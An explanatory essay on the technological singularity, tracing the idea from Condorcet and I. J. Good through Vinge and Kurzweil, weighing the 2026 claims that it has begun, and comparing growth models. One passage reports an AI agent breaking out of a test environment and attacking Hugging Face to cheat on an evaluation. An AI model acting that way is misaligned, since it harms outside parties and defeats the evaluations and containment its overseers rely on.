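# The technological singularity: what the idea means, the hopes and fears attached to it, and whether humanity can adapt

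## Origins of the idea and the basic terms

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for humans to foresee or keep up with. In most versions, the cause is artificial intelligence. The argument is that once machines can design machines, each generation could build a better successor, and people would no longer set the pace of change. Some who expect this look forward to an end to disease and poverty, while others expect humanity to lose control of its future or die out. Many scientists think it will not happen at all. The idea has had its present name in print since 1983, and until about 2010 people discussed it mostly outside universities.

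### Why the word "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down. *Are Singularities Real*, a PBS explainer, uses the example of 1/x, which equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and is undefined at x = 0.

Physicists adopted the word "singularity" for places where their equations break down. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, matter that forms a black hole by collapsing under its own weight ends up at a single point of infinite density. Paths through space-time end there after a finite time, as the physics blog Backreaction (2014) explains, and the theory cannot continue them. An event horizon surrounds the point. Light cannot cross this boundary outwards, so an observer outside cannot see in. Many physicists suspect that the infinity appears only because the theory is being applied to conditions where it no longer holds.

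The borrowed word therefore suggests two things, a quantity that becomes infinite and a region that nobody outside can see into. The writers who made the term famous meant the second. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil denied that the singularity involves a literal infinity. In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated the universe's capacity for intelligence at about 10<sup>90</sup> calculations per second, which is enormous but finite. He repeated in the sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), that the word is a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend such a radical shift with their present minds.

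An essay from the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, calls talk of a technological singularity a glaring misunderstanding of what singularities are. It adds that nobody may extend an exponential curve beyond the range where it holds. The first objection does not apply to Kurzweil, who never claimed that growth would become infinite. The second is more serious and does not depend on the word "singularity". The comparison with a black hole is also loose. A black hole's horizon hides its interior from every outside observer, however intelligent, but no law of nature forbids predictions about a world with advanced AI. PBS points out that the limit lies in the human mind.

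### Forerunners, real and claimed

How far back the idea goes depends on how loosely one defines it. Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, credits it first to Condorcet (1743–1794), a French mathematician and revolutionary. Prasad's argument starts from Condorcet's theorem of 1785. If each member of a group judges independently whether a statement is true, and each is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. When p is 0.6, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent.

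Prasad interprets Condorcet as seeing a feedback loop in which better collective judgement leads to better schooling, which raises p, and better medicine, which increases the number of people, and both improve judgement further. While hiding during the Terror, Condorcet wrote a history that described human progress as accelerating. In it, he predicted that average lifespans would keep lengthening for ever and suggested that education might improve the physical basis of the mind.

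Crediting Condorcet with originating the idea is a stretch. He did describe knowledge improving the means of producing knowledge, which the later idea requires. But the quantity that rises in his theorem is a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so its growth eventually slows, whereas growth in an intelligence explosion would accelerate. The improved minds he described are also human, better taught and more numerous. Prasad can include him only by defining the hypothesis broadly, as accelerating knowledge and technology that radically change humanity.

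Nineteenth-century writers came closer, because they wrote about machines. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) reprints an 1847 passage in which a magazine editor, R. Thornton, worried about a new mechanical calculator. Thornton wrote that such machines, once perfected, might think of a plan to remedy their own defects and then produce ideas beyond human understanding. A little later, the English novelist Samuel Butler argued that machines were evolving far faster than animals and would eventually replace people.

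According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration", which he extended to thought itself. He concluded that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing said that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect machines to take control (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments).

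### Von Neumann's remark and Good's machine

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of technological progress through an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Von Neumann was a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and the theory of computing. Ulam, his friend, recalled in a single sentence a conversation they had about ever faster technological progress and changes in how people live. Both seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life as we know it could not continue.

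That sentence supports few conclusions, though later writers have relied on it heavily, often as though von Neumann had proposed a theory. Ulam gave no date for the conversation and did not mention thinking machines. He put von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the preceding sentence but not in this one, so a reader cannot tell which man supplied the phrase "essential singularity." In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function takes almost every possible value, rather than tending to infinity. Both men would have known this, and the phrase may have been half a joke, since in the next paragraph Ulam described von Neumann's habit of making ironical comments on history in a mathematician's language.

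The British statistician I. J. Good (1959) described a mechanism for the singularity in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM. He said that a sufficiently good machine could start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. He thought this would lead to utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

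The famous version came six years later, in a paper that grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963, according to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

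The philosopher David Chalmers left out that proviso when he quoted the passage at the head of his 2010 paper, and others have ended the quotation at the same place. Without the proviso, Good seems to promise the benefit unconditionally. He made it depend on control, and he did not explain how anyone would secure that control.

### Vinge and the name

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied the word "singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He first said "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to an interview with him reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. The earliest printed use the dictionary has found is his 900-word article in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. In it he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater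 than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Part of his complaint was professional, because a novelist who wanted to set a believable story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

Vinge (1993) gave the idea its lasting form ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can simulate possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speed would open a similar gap between themselves and humans. He listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so, close links between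 people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He called the second and third intelligence amplification, and thought it very likely an easier route than pure AI.

Vinge knew about von Neumann's remark but thought it fell short because it seemed to concern ordinary progress. He considered a superhuman mind essential to the singularity. Without it, he wrote, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

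### Kurzweil, the summits and the philosophers

Kurzweil brought the term to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, but he changed its meaning. Vinge had used it for a point beyond which the future can't be predicted, while Kurzweil uses it for a merger of humans with their technology. He expects trends in computing, biology and very small-scale engineering to culminate in brains with extra layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, and he uses his "law of accelerating returns" to predict when this will happen. He argues that people will keep up because they will enhance their own cognition quickly enough to adapt during the transition, but this holds only if the enhancement arrives on time and reaches everyone who needs it.

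A movement formed around these ideas. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran a yearly Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012. In 2009 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis announced Singularity University, an unaccredited school for executives and graduates.

Academics had mostly ignored the idea until an invitation to the 2009 summit in New York prompted David Chalmers to write *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). He regretted the neglect, blamed it on the idea's speculative nature, and set out Good's reasoning as numbered premises that an opponent would have to deny one by one. Chalmers was already highly regarded for his work on consciousness, and his colleagues responded. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, presented the first of two special issues of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on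 the paper, and Chalmers eventually replied to 26 contributions. Daniel Dennett, for one, set the singularity aside and returned to an old dispute with Chalmers about consciousness.

The label later went out of fashion. Fisher and Severini argue that its assumptions survived among technologists who now prefer to speak of AGI.

### Four terms

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary considerably, so whether AGI has arrived depends on which one is used. In a 2024 interview that ZME Science quotes, Kurzweil set a higher bar, requiring AI to do everything any human can do, at a superior level.

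*Superintelligence* is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all intellectual tasks. It is close to what Good called ultraintelligence. Chalmers suggests calling a system superintelligent if it is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

*Recursive self-improvement* is the feedback loop in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems. Engineers already run a weak form of this loop when they use one model to write code for the next, and it may stay weak. People who predict an intelligence explosion make a much stronger claim, that the loop will run as a rapid chain of improvements.

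*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Good's wish for machines that aim to serve people is an early statement of the problem. Some authors, including Prasad, instead speak of aligning AI with human values. The two goals conflict whenever a user intends something bad.

### The forecasts in December 2026

Charles Platt, a correspondent of Vinge's, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years. Vinge named calendar dates so that his own deadline could not slip. Others also named dates.

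| Forecaster | Forecast | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, before 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open, four years left |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity by 2021 | Wrong; he had abandoned it by 2010 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Open, and plausible |
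| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | Singularity around 2045 | Open |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Surprised by human-level AI before about 2040; more likely than not before 2100 | Open; the first half looks shaky |

Good's prediction was clearly wrong. Vinge's is harder to judge because he had in mind an intelligence that drives progress by itself, and although AI now beats experts at some research tasks, people still choose most of the goals. Vinge said that if his prediction failed, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, but it did not. By Kurzweil's figures, a dollar in 2024 bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005.

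Many critics in 2005 thought Kurzweil's date for human-level AI was rash, but it looks much less so now. In his ZME Science interview, he expected AI to match the most skilled humans "in most respects" by 2029, and allowed a few more years for Oscar-winning screenplays and deep new philosophical insights. His 2045 date requires nanotechnology that links brains to computers, and good language models are hardly evidence for that. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so the cautious forecasters may have been wrong too.

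By 2024 Kurzweil could list AI systems that had mastered Go, passed bar exams, diagnosed cancer and turned plain-language instructions into computer code. Companies pay people well for much of that work, so company boards began to discuss the singularity. By the autumn of 2026 leaders of several AI companies were saying publicly that it had begun.

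## Three meanings of "the singularity"

To check whether the singularity has begun, we need to know what the speaker means by the word. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) listed nine meanings. They include a crisis that grows out of rising complexity, a shift to new forms of organisation, and progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, which he says few people, if any, find plausible. He thinks most of the discussion falls into three groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2007) had already described these as schools of thought in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, and was annoyed that people kept mashing them into "Singularity paste". He separated each school's core claim from its strong claim, and argued that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to contradict one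 another.

### The definitions

*Accelerating change* means that technology improves at an ever faster rate along a long historical trend. The core claim is that technology helps to produce more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to the future, even though people tend to expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a new technology will arrive. Kurzweil is its best-known advocate.

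The *prediction horizon* is a point beyond which humans cannot foresee events because smarter minds shape them. Yudkowsky calls it the event horizon and attributes the idea to Vinge. Its core claim is that humans have been the most intelligent beings on Earth for a hundred thousand years, and that a future with smarter ones would differ from the present in kind, not just in having better gadgets. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable.

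The *intelligence explosion* is Good's rapid chain of machines that design better machines. The core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. For the strong claim, Yudkowsky uses the analogy of a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each fission triggers more than one further fission on average. Suppose that each improvement makes possible, on average, *k* further improvements of similar size. If *k* is 0.9, the chain dies out after about ten improvements, including the first. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains about 117 improvements. A small difference in *k* therefore separates a modest boost from runaway growth, and nobody can infer *k* merely from the fact that AI helps with AI research.

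Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology, or produces chips. It predicts that automation will reach software first and chip production last. An explosion might need only the software loop, or it might also need one or both of the others. Anyone who announces an explosion should say which of these loops is complete.

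Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) supplied a scheme for comparing such claims in *Singularity Hypotheses*. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a sceptical philosophy paper, restates the scheme. In its version, a singularity hypothesis has three parts: a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

| Sense | Quantity | Growth | Break in history |
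|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Performance of technology, such as computing per dollar | Exponential or faster | Change outruns people's ability to absorb it |
| Prediction horizon | Intelligence of the smartest minds | Any growth that carries it well past the human level | Human forecasts stop working |
| Intelligence explosion | Machines' ability to design machines | Each generation speeds up the next | Superintelligence arrives |

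The prediction horizon fits the scheme badly because it does not require acceleration. The scheme is still useful as a checklist, since measurements can't contradict a speaker's claim until the speaker names a quantity.

### One without the others

Sandberg's overview includes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which change accelerates without intelligent machines or any increase in human intelligence. Technology grows in proportion to both the population and the existing technology, since more people have more ideas and each idea builds on earlier ones. Better technology then feeds more people. The number of people added each year rises with the square of the population, so growth becomes explosive.

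Sandberg's example of a horizon without acceleration is what he calls a linear takeover. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises along a straight line, *a* + *bt*, where *t* is time. For years people barely notice, because they are poor at telling apart minds far below their own level. Then the machines cross the narrow range between an ordinary human and a brilliant one and keep improving at the same rate. To the people watching, this looks like a sudden leap. Human engineers could have designed every one of these machines themselves, so the scenario doesn't require an intelligence explosion either.

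An example of an intelligence explosion on its own is a little harder to invent. Suppose technology in general has been slowing down for decades when one laboratory builds a program that repeatedly redesigns itself, always with the aim of proving whatever theorems its owners submit. The long historical trend was not accelerating, and if the program's aim stays fixed, people can foresee what it will do with its intelligence even though they can't follow its reasoning.

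The meanings conflict when people add dates. Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029. A strict horizon would make prediction impossible shortly after that, yet he describes the world of 2045, some sixteen years later. An intelligence explosion would also undermine his date, because research would run at machine speed and whatever he expects in 2045 should arrive much sooner. Yudkowsky raises both objections to anyone who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. Vinge's forecast avoids the contradiction because it dates only the arrival of superhuman intelligence and doesn't predict what follows.

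### Can anyone predict a smarter mind?

Vinge thought science-fiction writers were the first to notice the horizon, as "an opaque wall across the future". He argued for it with analogies to animals and people, but these don't prove it.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* makes a tighter argument using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. An ordinary player who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could make the same moves and play at least as well. Ordinary players don't play that well, so they cannot predict its moves.

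The argument is sound, but it shows only that the moves are unpredictable. Yudkowsky replied to the stronger claim in *Belief in Intelligence*. He cannot predict Kasparov's next move, and his best guess would be the same for a lesser grandmaster in the same position. Yet he confidently predicts that Kasparov would beat the lesser grandmaster, and a game between them could prove him wrong. He also imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive, because he knows that the friend wants to get there and drives well enough. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, makes the general point that as an agent becomes more intelligent, an observer should become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome.

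This shows that people can know something about smarter minds, but it is less reassuring than it first seems, because predicting the outcome requires knowing the mind's goal. The rules of chess define the goal, but the makers of a superhuman AI might be mistaken about what it is trying to achieve. They would then know that it will probably succeed, but not what the result would be.

A system's moves matter too, because unlike moves on a chessboard, they can do harm. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, to try to cheat on an internal evaluation. People had set the agent's goal, but knowing it did not lead them to foresee a break-in at another company. A surprise of this kind does not require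 a superior mind. Arbital notes that a less competent system can also surprise people if it searches among options that they find hard to handle.

How much we can predict about life after the singularity depends on what kind of superhuman mind brings it about. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running at great speed, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of thinking. A sped-up human mind would do roughly what people would do with more time, so we could foresee at least the kind of thing it would do. Only strong superhumanity would justify describing the singularity as a wall that blocks our view of the future, and Vinge admitted that it is hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like.

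The philosopher Karl Popper had argued that foresight is limited even without superhuman minds. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict this growth by scientific methods, so nobody can predict the future course of history. As in the argument about Deep Blue, where anyone who could predict the move would already have it, anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it.

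Popper limited his conclusion much as the chess reply does. He allowed conditional social predictions, such as that certain economic developments will occur under certain conditions. For example, we can expect a well-funded industry to find cheaper batteries even if we can't describe them yet. If Popper was right, there has always been a horizon beyond which people couldn't predict, and Vinge added a reason to think it will move much closer. This claim about degree is easier to defend than the claim that there will be an absolute barrier to prediction.

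If the horizon is strict, though, and people can know nothing about what lies beyond it, then nobody has grounds to expect either an end to disease or human extinction. Preparation would be pointless too, because a safety law is worth passing only if someone can estimate, even roughly, what difference it will make. The only policy left is delay, which might appeal to someone who prefers a foreseeable future to an unforeseeable one. That preference would be a matter of temperament, since a strict horizon rules out any evidence that the unforeseeable future is worse.

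Vinge did not hold the strict view consistently. He subtitled his essay *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, listed extinction among the possibilities, and urged people to use their freedom to set the starting conditions. He also described the minds that would exist after the singularity, which could copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate far faster than speech allows. In a debate five years later, he weakened his claim to "qualitatively less understandable". Robin Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and had little objection to the milder wording.

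The milder horizon also has the advantage of being measurable. Each year, forecasters could assign probabilities to what AI might do over the next year, then score their predictions afterwards. If careful forecasters' scores steadily worsened until they were hardly better than guessing, the horizon would be close.

### The declarations of 2026

Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, made the most concrete of the year's announcements. In *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, Stripe's transcript of a company event, Patrick Collison recalls opening the previous day by proclaiming it day 119 of the singularity. Counting from 1 January, that was 29 April. Stripe (2026) explained the remark in a letter to its investors on 19 August, which also announced its largest acquisition. *The silicon god delusion*, a mocking commentary, reprints the passage.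 The founders called the term fuzzy and perhaps already overworked, distanced themselves from millenarian forecasts, and wrote that they "simply saw a large inflection in long-run trends", such as the rate at which people start new firms.

That is a modest form of accelerating change. The commentary ridicules the letter's vague ideas and certain tone, but Stripe at least named a quantity, unlike most of the other speakers, and it had figures. First-half revenue rose 41 per cent from a year earlier and free cash flow rose 43 per cent, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that incorporations through Atlas, Stripe's service for forming companies, more than doubled. New sign-ups rose 50 per cent, the largest jump in the company's history, and the median new customer of 2026 was earning 50 per cent more than the 2025 intake had at the same stage.

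These are large changes, but Stripe's data cover an unusual slice of the economy. By its own count, 88 per cent of the companies on the Forbes AI 50 list build on its platform, so an AI boom would show up there first and most strongly. Kahn also cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of US Census Bureau data, which found that one-person firms have risen 20 per cent since 2025 while larger firms have formed at a roughly flat rate. The institute attributes the rise to AI agents that let one person do the work of several employees. That is a real effect on how people work, but the number of new one-person firms is a poor measure of how fast technology improves.

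A single jump in the rate at which people start firms is also not an acceleration. Stripe will have been right if the rate keeps climbing for several years, but if it returns to its old trend, 2026 will look like a one-off step.

Stripe evidently used "inflection" to mean an upward bend, but in Sandberg's list it means the point where growth begins to slow. Knowledge *X* might grow along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling *K*, at a speed proportional to *X*(*K* − *X*). Growth is fastest at the inflection point, when *X* is half of *K*, and slows from then on. A company at that point on an S-curve would also see record growth. An early document of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, defined the singularity as this inflection point. Yudkowsky dismissed the definition because no consequences followed from it.

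Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, applied a more demanding test when he told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on 17 October that the singularity had begun that year. The lecture, published two days later in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), defines the singularity as AI increasing the pace of science and technology so drastically that humans struggle to keep up. Clark took its title, "Inside the Event Horizon", from the language of the prediction horizon, and he quoted Vinge on the need to discard existing models. But he then told his audience of economists and bankers what to expect in the coming years and how to share in the benefits, so he was using the term to mean accelerating change caused by AI.

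Clark noted that for half a century most countries have employed more and more researchers while each researcher has produced less. His claim would be true if output per researcher began a sustained rise across many sciences, but false if the gains stayed within software and mathematics, where computers can check much of the work. His evidence came mostly from those two fields. He cited AI contributions to famous problems such as Navier–Stokes, and Anthropic's researchers, who produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

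Mathematicians are already struggling to keep up with AI. In October OpenAI released 722 papers on more than 370 open problems, and Kahn reports that working through the proofs will take mathematicians months and perhaps years. In medicine, AI may find a drug faster, but researchers still have to wait to see how it affects patients. In September Insilico Medicine announced the first dose in a trial of a lung drug it had created with generative AI, and it expects to enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks.

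Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July, "We're now, like, in the singularity." He added that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment over lunch without taking it very seriously. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defines the term as AI that can improve itself, but that is the broadcaster's definition, not Altman's. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the lunchtime subject as superintelligent AI, so he most likely meant that superintelligent AI already exists.

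The best evidence against it comes from Altman himself. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity" in a podcast released on 6 December. He said that models were still in the process of becoming much smarter than people, and described full recursive self-improvement as a button that someone might yet push. He found it hard to say what such models could do or how quickly, and wanted limits on them so that people could still make good predictions about the future.

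By December, then, he was describing both an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon as still to come. He would be right about the explosion if AI systems soon carried out the whole cycle of designing, training and testing their successors without people. If people are still directing that work in the early 2030s, the explosion was not as close as he suggested. Altman set no deadline, and said he could not make a confident prediction even about 2029.

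One could defend his July statement by treating the singularity as gradual, as he had in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. But a change with no threshold can't be dated to a particular month.

Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, rejected the July statement for a different reason. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas the models that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. This is a sensible test for loss of control, but none of the three senses of "the singularity" requires AI to meet it. An intelligence explosion could still occur if the ultraintelligent machine stayed docile, as Good imagined.

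In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) applies a stricter standard to the explosion itself. He grants that some systems already improve parts of their own machinery. AlphaEvolve, for example, proposes changes to algorithms, including some that its developers use to train its underlying language model. But he denies that improving components under human direction amounts to a self-sustaining process, and compares it to making the chemical parts of a cell without being able to assemble a living one. His standard is a fair description of what full autonomy would require, but it does not apply to Clark or Stripe, because science and business can speed up a great deal while people remain involved.

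Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity", according to Kahn, and wrote much the same on X in July under a post about recent AI advances. In February 2025 he had said humanity was on the singularity's event horizon. He did not define the term in any of these remarks, so we can only say what he would be claiming under each meaning.

Klainerman interprets the event horizon as a point of no return, reached when AI can improve itself autonomously. On that reading, a successful worldwide halt to AI development would prove Musk wrong. If Musk meant that the future has become unforeseeable, a good forecasting record would prove him wrong. The metaphor itself provides no way to test the claim, because in general relativity a traveller who falls into a large enough black hole notices nothing special when crossing the horizon.

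Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious but just as vague. He said on a Stanford podcast that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", which suggests a gradual rise with the steep part still to come. Of the three senses, accelerating change fits best. He would be wrong if AI progress levelled off before speeding up, but he gave no timescale, so a long wait alone would not disprove his claim.

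## Is technological change accelerating?

Accelerating change is the easiest of the three senses to test, because records of population, economic output and the price of computing go back decades or centuries. But people use "accelerating" for two kinds of growth. In the first, the percentage growth rate stays the same but the amount added rises each year, as with savings at a fixed interest rate. In the second, the percentage itself keeps rising, which makes growth much faster, and only this kind can reach a mathematical singularity.

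### Three growth curves

Let *A* stand for some quantity, such as the computing power a dollar buys, and d*A*/d*t* for the speed at which it grows. In exponential growth, the speed is proportional to the size:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*

The constant *k* is the growth rate, and *A* doubles every 0.69/*k* years while the growth lasts. *A* can become enormous, but it is finite at every date.

Logistic growth, the S-curve behind the Extropians' inflection point, starts in almost the same way and then levels off at its ceiling *K*:

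d*A*/d*t* = *kA*(1 − *A*/*K*)

While *A* is small compared with *K*, the bracket is too close to 1 to have a noticeable effect. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that exponential growth is often the start of such an S-curve, because some effect like overcrowding starts tiny and eventually dominates.

Hyperbolic growth follows

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>, with *r* greater than 1.

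Here the percentage growth rate rises with *A*, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the shrinking times add up to a finite total. A small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/(*kA*<sup>*r*</sup>). Adding up these times from the starting value *A*<sub>0</sub> to infinity gives the moment when the formula blows up:

*t*\* = *A*<sub>0</sub><sup>1−*r*</sup> / (*k*(*r* − 1))

If *A*<sub>0</sub> and *k* both equal 1, then *t*\* is 1 when *r* = 2 and 10 when *r* = 1.1. An exponent only slightly above 1 delays the infinity but does not prevent it. The table compares the three curves for the same starting values, with a logistic ceiling of 100.

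| Time | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic, *r* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 60 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 99 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 99.6 | 22,026 | Infinite |

At time 1 the curves differ by about 7 per cent, less than the error in most historical data. Someone with only early data can fit all three curves to it and get three very different forecasts.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Ord's example is d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, which makes the logarithm of *A* grow exponentially. He says self-improving AI could follow a true hyperbola only if its generation time, the time each round of self-improvement takes, shrank towards zero. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The date *t*\* is useful mainly as the latest time by which something missing from the model must have changed the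 course of growth.

### The 1960 doomsday formula

The best-known hyperbola of this kind goes to infinity on 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science* in November 1960. They disagreed with the usual population models, in which crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. They argued that because people can communicate, a larger population can form a stronger coalition against nature and improve its living conditions, so they made the growth rate rise with population size.

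They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the curve that fitted them best. The growth rate turned out to be almost exactly proportional to the population, so the exponent *r* was about 2. With *t* as the calendar year, their formula for the population *N* was

*N* = 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup> / (2026.87 − *t*)<sup>0.99</sup>

The formula typically deviated from the historical estimates by about 7 per cent. The three also calculated that, using the population figures of their own day, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The formula worked less well for the distant past, putting the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

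The exact day was a joke, as 2026.87 falls in mid-November and the 13th was von Foerster's birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs that the small print gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way (*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026).

The table compares the formula's results for the middle of each year with World Bank figures from FRED's *Population, Total for World*. The last figure, for the predicted date, comes from DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

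| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.44 |
| 1993 | 5.56 | 5.56 |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.16 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.85 |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | About 8.3 |

For three decades the real population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a paper in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule." The prediction caught up with the real population in 1993, and the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, dates the formula's decline from that year.

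The trend had broken much earlier. According to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023), the growth rate peaked at 2.2 per cent in 1962 and 1963, and has since halved. The formula required it to keep rising, from 1.5 per cent in 1960 to 3.8 per cent in 2000 and over 15 per cent in 2020. To reach that last figure, most women of childbearing age would have had to give birth every year. Yet the total population stayed on or above the curve for thirty years after its growth rate stopped following the equation. A trend's growth rate is therefore a better guide to whether it is still accelerating than its level, which can stay on the expected curve for decades after the rate starts to fall.

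Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation, but it is a little unfair to von Foerster, because the 1960 paper ended by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the average family to just above two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and says it was tongue-in-cheek. According to Rocha, von Foerster wanted people to act on population growth before finite resources forced them to, and he thought past data were a poor guide to systems that adapt.

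The formula failed because one link in the feedback loop in Kremer's model broke. In the second half of the twentieth century, people began to use their gains for something other than larger families. Larger populations may still produce better technology, since eight billion people presumably have more ideas than three billion. But a loop like this accelerates only while every link holds, and the formula's good fit over two thousand years did not show which link would fail.

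### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil's case depends on computing, where progress doesn't require population growth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that evolution and technology both use the products of one stage to build the next, so each stage comes faster. His mathematical version, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), is an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. It assumes that the power of computers, *V*, is proportional to knowledge of how to build them, *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*. Combining the two gives d*W*/d*t* = *cW*, where *c* is a constant, which is ordinary exponential growth.

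Kurzweil thought his data showed faster growth, with the growth rate itself rising exponentially, so he added a second factor, spending on computing that also grows exponentially. Together they produce a double exponential, the same kind of curve as Ord's *A* log *A*. The curve is finite at every date, which fits Kurzweil's denial that the singularity involves a literal infinity. This also means that no particular year follows from the law alone.

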